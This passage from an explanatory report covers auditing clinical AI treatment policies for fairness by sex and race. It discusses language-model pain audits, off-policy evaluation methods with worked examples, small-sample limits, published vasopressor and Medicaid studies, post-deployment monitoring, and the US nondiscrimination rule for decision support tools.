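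Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For a White man, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Two copies of the same Gemma model, running on different systems and at different numerical precision, differed by about 25 percentage points on this measure. A hospital therefore has to audit the exact configuration it will use.

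Other audits have found differences. Young and Matthews cite the original Q-Pain study, in which the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently across groups defined by race and gender. They also cite their own earlier study of emergency triage, in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers from five commercial models. In another study, the accuracy of twelve models on medical questions differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups.

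The share of changed answers needs a baseline, because language models also change their answers when the question stays the same. One study that Young and Matthews cite found such changes in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs, depending on the model. In the pain audit, changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the same question did.

The pain audit is good evidence that these models don't reproduce a large racial gap in pain ratings when they answer short, clearly organized cases. It provides little evidence about how they handle long clinical notes, and the commercial models it tested, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were not their developers' strongest. A policy fitted to hospital records needs its own test because it learns from the clinicians' decisions in those records.

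### Estimating how each group would fare

Equal recommendations can still lead to unequal results, so the auditor also needs to use off-policy evaluation to estimate each group's outcomes under the policy from records of past care. Assessing value fairness requires these estimates.

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to stays in which clinicians happened to do what the policy recommends. Let b(a | s) be the probability that clinicians choose action a in state s. The weight of a stay is the product over its time steps t:

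> w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

With G as the total reward in a stay, the ordinary estimate for a group of n patients is (1/n) Σ wG. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights instead:

> V = Σ wG / Σ w

Suppose ten women are in the same state and each faces a single treatment decision. Clinicians gave four of them a vasopressor, and three of those four survived. The policy would treat all ten. Each treated woman gets a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and each untreated woman gets zero. The ordinary and weighted estimates of survival are both 75%. But if the auditor's model of clinicians' behaviour wrongly put b, the probability that they treat, at 0.25, each treated woman's weight would be 4. The ordinary estimate would then be an impossible 120%, while the weighted estimate would still be 75%.

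Weighting cancels only errors that affect all stays equally. If the model estimates a probability of 0.75 at every step where clinicians' true probability is 0.80, an 18-step stay gets a weight 3.2 times too large. If that happens only for the sickest Black patients, they dominate the estimate for their group. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that neural networks gave badly calibrated probabilities for sepsis treatment. A simpler model based on the most similar recorded patients was better calibrated and produced better estimates. An auditor should check calibration separately in each group.

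*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids these products of probabilities. It trains a model to predict Q(s, a), the expected total reward. For each recorded step with reward r and next state s′, the training target is:

> r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The factor γ discounts later rewards. The algorithm starts with a rough Q, calculates the targets, refits Q to them and repeats. The auditor then averages the predictions over the first states of all stays in one group, such as women's stays.

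This method uses every record, including those in which clinicians departed from the policy, so its estimates usually vary less. But when data on a small group are sparse, it can apply patterns from a larger group. Suppose a treatment raises survival by 5 percentage points in White patients and has no effect in Black patients. A model that omits race, fitted to data in which 86% of patients are White, would predict a gain of 4.3 points for both groups. The interval around that estimate could be narrow and still exclude a group's true gain.

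A doubly robust estimate again corrects the model's prediction with weighted errors. For a single decision:

> V = mean of [Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) + w × (G − Q(s, recorded action))]

If the model had predicted 65% survival for the ten women, the correction would add 10 points and bring the estimate back to 75%. Over a long stay, the correction eventually stops applying. If the policy recommends a single action at each step, the weight drops to zero the first time clinicians did something else, and from then on the estimate for that patient depends on the model alone.

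### How few patients remain

The products in importance sampling shrink quickly. If clinicians agree with such a policy in 80% of four-hour steps, and agreement at each step is independent of the others, they will match it at all 18 steps over 72 hours in 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of stays. The table applies this calculation to 4,929 White and 812 Black patients who stayed at least 72 hours.

| | White patients | Black patients |
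|---|---|---|
| All stays | 4,929 | 812 |
| Match for the first 24 hours | 1,292 | 213 |
| Match for all 72 hours | 89 | 15 |
| 95% interval for survival if about 80% of the matching 72-hour patients survive | 70% to 87% | 55% to 93% |

With these numbers, survival under the policy would have to differ by about 31 percentage points between the groups for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Evaluating only the first 24 hours of treatment lowers the detectable difference to about 8 points but ignores later decisions.

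Even 15 patients may be an overestimate, because the weights are rarely equal. If one of the 15 stays has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size is about 5. An auditor should therefore report the number of patients, the effective sample size and the interval for every group. A single effective sample size for the whole cohort can look adequate while the figure for Black patients is close to zero.

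Small differences in agreement greatly change how many stays match the policy. If clinicians followed the policy in 75% of steps for Black patients instead of 80%, only about 5 of the 812 stays would match for 72 hours. The policy is therefore hardest to evaluate for groups whose care differed most from its recommendations, which are often the groups an auditor most wants to know about.

Sometimes there are no matching records because the policy recommends something that clinicians almost never did. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* reports a range in such cases. Suppose 80% of patients survive when the policy's recommendation has support in the records, and the policy makes an unsupported recommendation for 10% of White patients and 25% of Black patients. If anywhere from none to all of the patients with unsupported recommendations could survive, the overall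 survival rate is between 72% and 82% for White patients and between 60% and 85% for Black patients. The auditor shouldn't assume the lower figure, because a rare treatment isn't necessarily dangerous.

Off-policy evaluation is uncertain even when all patients are analyzed together. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a thesis comparing three ways of learning a policy, found substantial variability and overlapping intervals with both weighted importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation. Severity that is hidden or poorly adjusted for can also bias the estimates, as in Rhee's stroke study. A policy refitted with another seed or reward may behave differently.

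### What published evaluations report by sex and race

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested their vasopressin rule on 10,217 patients from three databases other than the one used to derive it. Besides comparing recommendations, they compared the rule's estimated reward and its association with survival by sex, race and age, and found no significant differences. Their racial groups were Black, White, and a third that combined everyone else with patients of unknown race.

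The rule's overall odds ratio for death was 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The table shows roughly how precise the same result would be in each group if precision depended only on the number of patients.

| | Patients | Approximate 95% interval around an odds ratio of 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 7,468 | 0.71 to 0.92 |
| Women | 4,474 | 0.69 to 0.96 |
| Black patients | 1,064 | 0.58 to 1.14 |

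For Black patients, the data would be consistent with a large benefit or a modest harm. Therefore, finding no significant difference between Black and White patients is weak evidence that the rule works equally well for both.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also used weighted importance sampling. Across the three outside databases, the rule's estimated advantage over clinicians was 31 on the reward scale, with an interval of 15 to 52. Among 628 patients set aside from the original database, the estimate was 15, but its interval of −48 to 129 made it almost uninformative. The study had fewer than twice that many Black patients outside the original database.

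Clinicians also rarely matched the rule exactly. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. About 35 of those 338 would be Black if Black patients made up the same share of them as of the whole cohort. The E-value for the survival result was 1.46, so a fairly weak unrecorded factor could explain it.

Two studies of Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, also give results by group. Their policies recommend how care coordinators should contact patients, for example by phone or with a home visit. All the researchers work for Waymark, the company that supplied the data.

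In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) report doubly robust estimates by race. The reward is negative after an adverse event, such as an emergency visit, and zero otherwise, so values closer to zero are better.

| | Number | Estimated value under the policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 430 | −0.123 (−0.153 to −0.095) |
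| White | 713 | −0.127 (−0.151 to −0.107) |
| Asian | 99 | −0.156 (−0.224 to −0.103) |
| Hispanic | 111 | −0.199 (−0.273 to −0.130) |
| Other | 647 | −0.206 (−0.235 to −0.180) |

The intervals are widest for the two smallest groups. The "Other" group does worse than White patients, but this doesn't show that the policy disadvantages it, because its members may have had more emergencies under any policy. Comparing policies within each group is more useful. An alternative policy that imitates staff, with extra weight for under-represented groups, had the same estimated value to three decimal places as the main policy in all five groups, so this evaluation doesn't show a difference between them.

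The study's main comparison between women and men is the share of situations that the system classified as safe enough to learn from, which was 87.8% for both. The researchers had set a separate risk cut-off for each sex to make those shares equal, so the result shows that the adjustment worked but doesn't establish that the recommendations are fair. The study also shows how fitted Q evaluation can fail, because a neural-network version gave values as high as +4.2 for a policy trained with another method, which is impossible when no reward is above zero.

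The other study, *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025), is much larger, with 168,126 patients. It reports average returns of −0.184 for women and −0.195 for men, and −0.150 for Black patients and −0.177 for White patients. These appear to be the rewards observed under actual care, not estimates of what the policy would achieve. Basu and colleagues also counted patients of unknown sex as men, and the racial groups add up to 266,465, far more than the number of patients.

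A model trained to imitate the staff in that study picked the recorded action 11.1% of the time, the same rate as random guessing among nine actions. If the recorded state contains so little of the information staff acted on, adjusting for it can't make the groups comparable. Neither Medicaid study is good evidence that its policy would serve every group equally well.

### Before and after deployment

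A hospital can learn more by running the policy silently, so that it produces recommendations for current patients but clinicians don't see them. This exposes problems that don't appear in cleaned research data. For example, if laboratory results arrive later for one group, the policy will use older information about those patients. The auditor can repeat the field-swap test on live records, then compare how often the policy and clinicians agree, by sex and race, at each level of severity. Low agreement in one group is a reason to review cases, since either the clinicians or the policy could be wrong.

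Silent running can't show whether the policy improves outcomes. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use of their rule would require randomised trials. Investigators should state in advance how precisely a trial will estimate the effect in each group, because the policy may improve outcomes overall but not in a small group.

Once clinicians see the recommendations, the audit has to include their responses. Suppose the policy recommends a vasopressor for 70% of severely ill women and 70% of equally ill men, but clinicians override that advice for 25% of the women and 15% of the men. If they give the drug only when the policy recommends it, 52.5% of the women and 59.5% of the men receive it, even though the policy recommended it equally often for both groups. The overrides might be right if the policy overestimates how much women need the drug, so clinicians should record a reason for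 each override.

An auditor would need roughly 560 Black patients and 5,000 White patients, counting one decision for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point racial difference in an override rate of about 20%. A hospital with 1,000 eligible patients a year, a tenth of them Black, would need more than five years to reach those numbers. Hospitals that use the same policy should pool their results but still check each site for its own problems.

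Auditors also need to repeat the audit whenever the policy, its software or the patient population changes. Data collected after deployment are harder to interpret because clinicians' decisions partly reflect the policy's advice. High agreement between clinicians and the policy may mean the advice is good or clinicians have stopped questioning it. If the developers retrain the policy on those decisions, it can learn its own mistakes as if they were normal care. Basu and colleagues recommend regular safety and equity reviews, a way for clinicians to opt out, and clear documentation of the intended use.

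### The US rule on decision support tools

American hospitals that receive federal funding have a legal duty to look for some of these problems. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) prohibits them from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find.

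The regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, doesn't prescribe a statistical test or an acceptable difference between groups. Deleting the sex and race fields might take a policy outside the duty to identify and mitigate, though most clinical policies also use age, which the duty covers too. The general ban on discrimination would still apply. According to the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, the government refused to exempt organisations that use a tool only for its intended purpose. The government will consider an organisation's size and resources when judging whether its efforts were reasonable.

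The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions and confirms that the others, including 92.210, remain in force.

A later change may matter more for race. In July, HHS (2026), the federal health department, announced that it was ending liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI, the civil rights law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact is when a practice disadvantages a group unintentionally. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the change took effect immediately. The change does not itself repeal 92.210, but Section 1557 relies on Title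 VI for its protection against racial discrimination, so it is unclear how the department would now treat a policy that never uses race but still recommends less treatment for equally ill Black patients.
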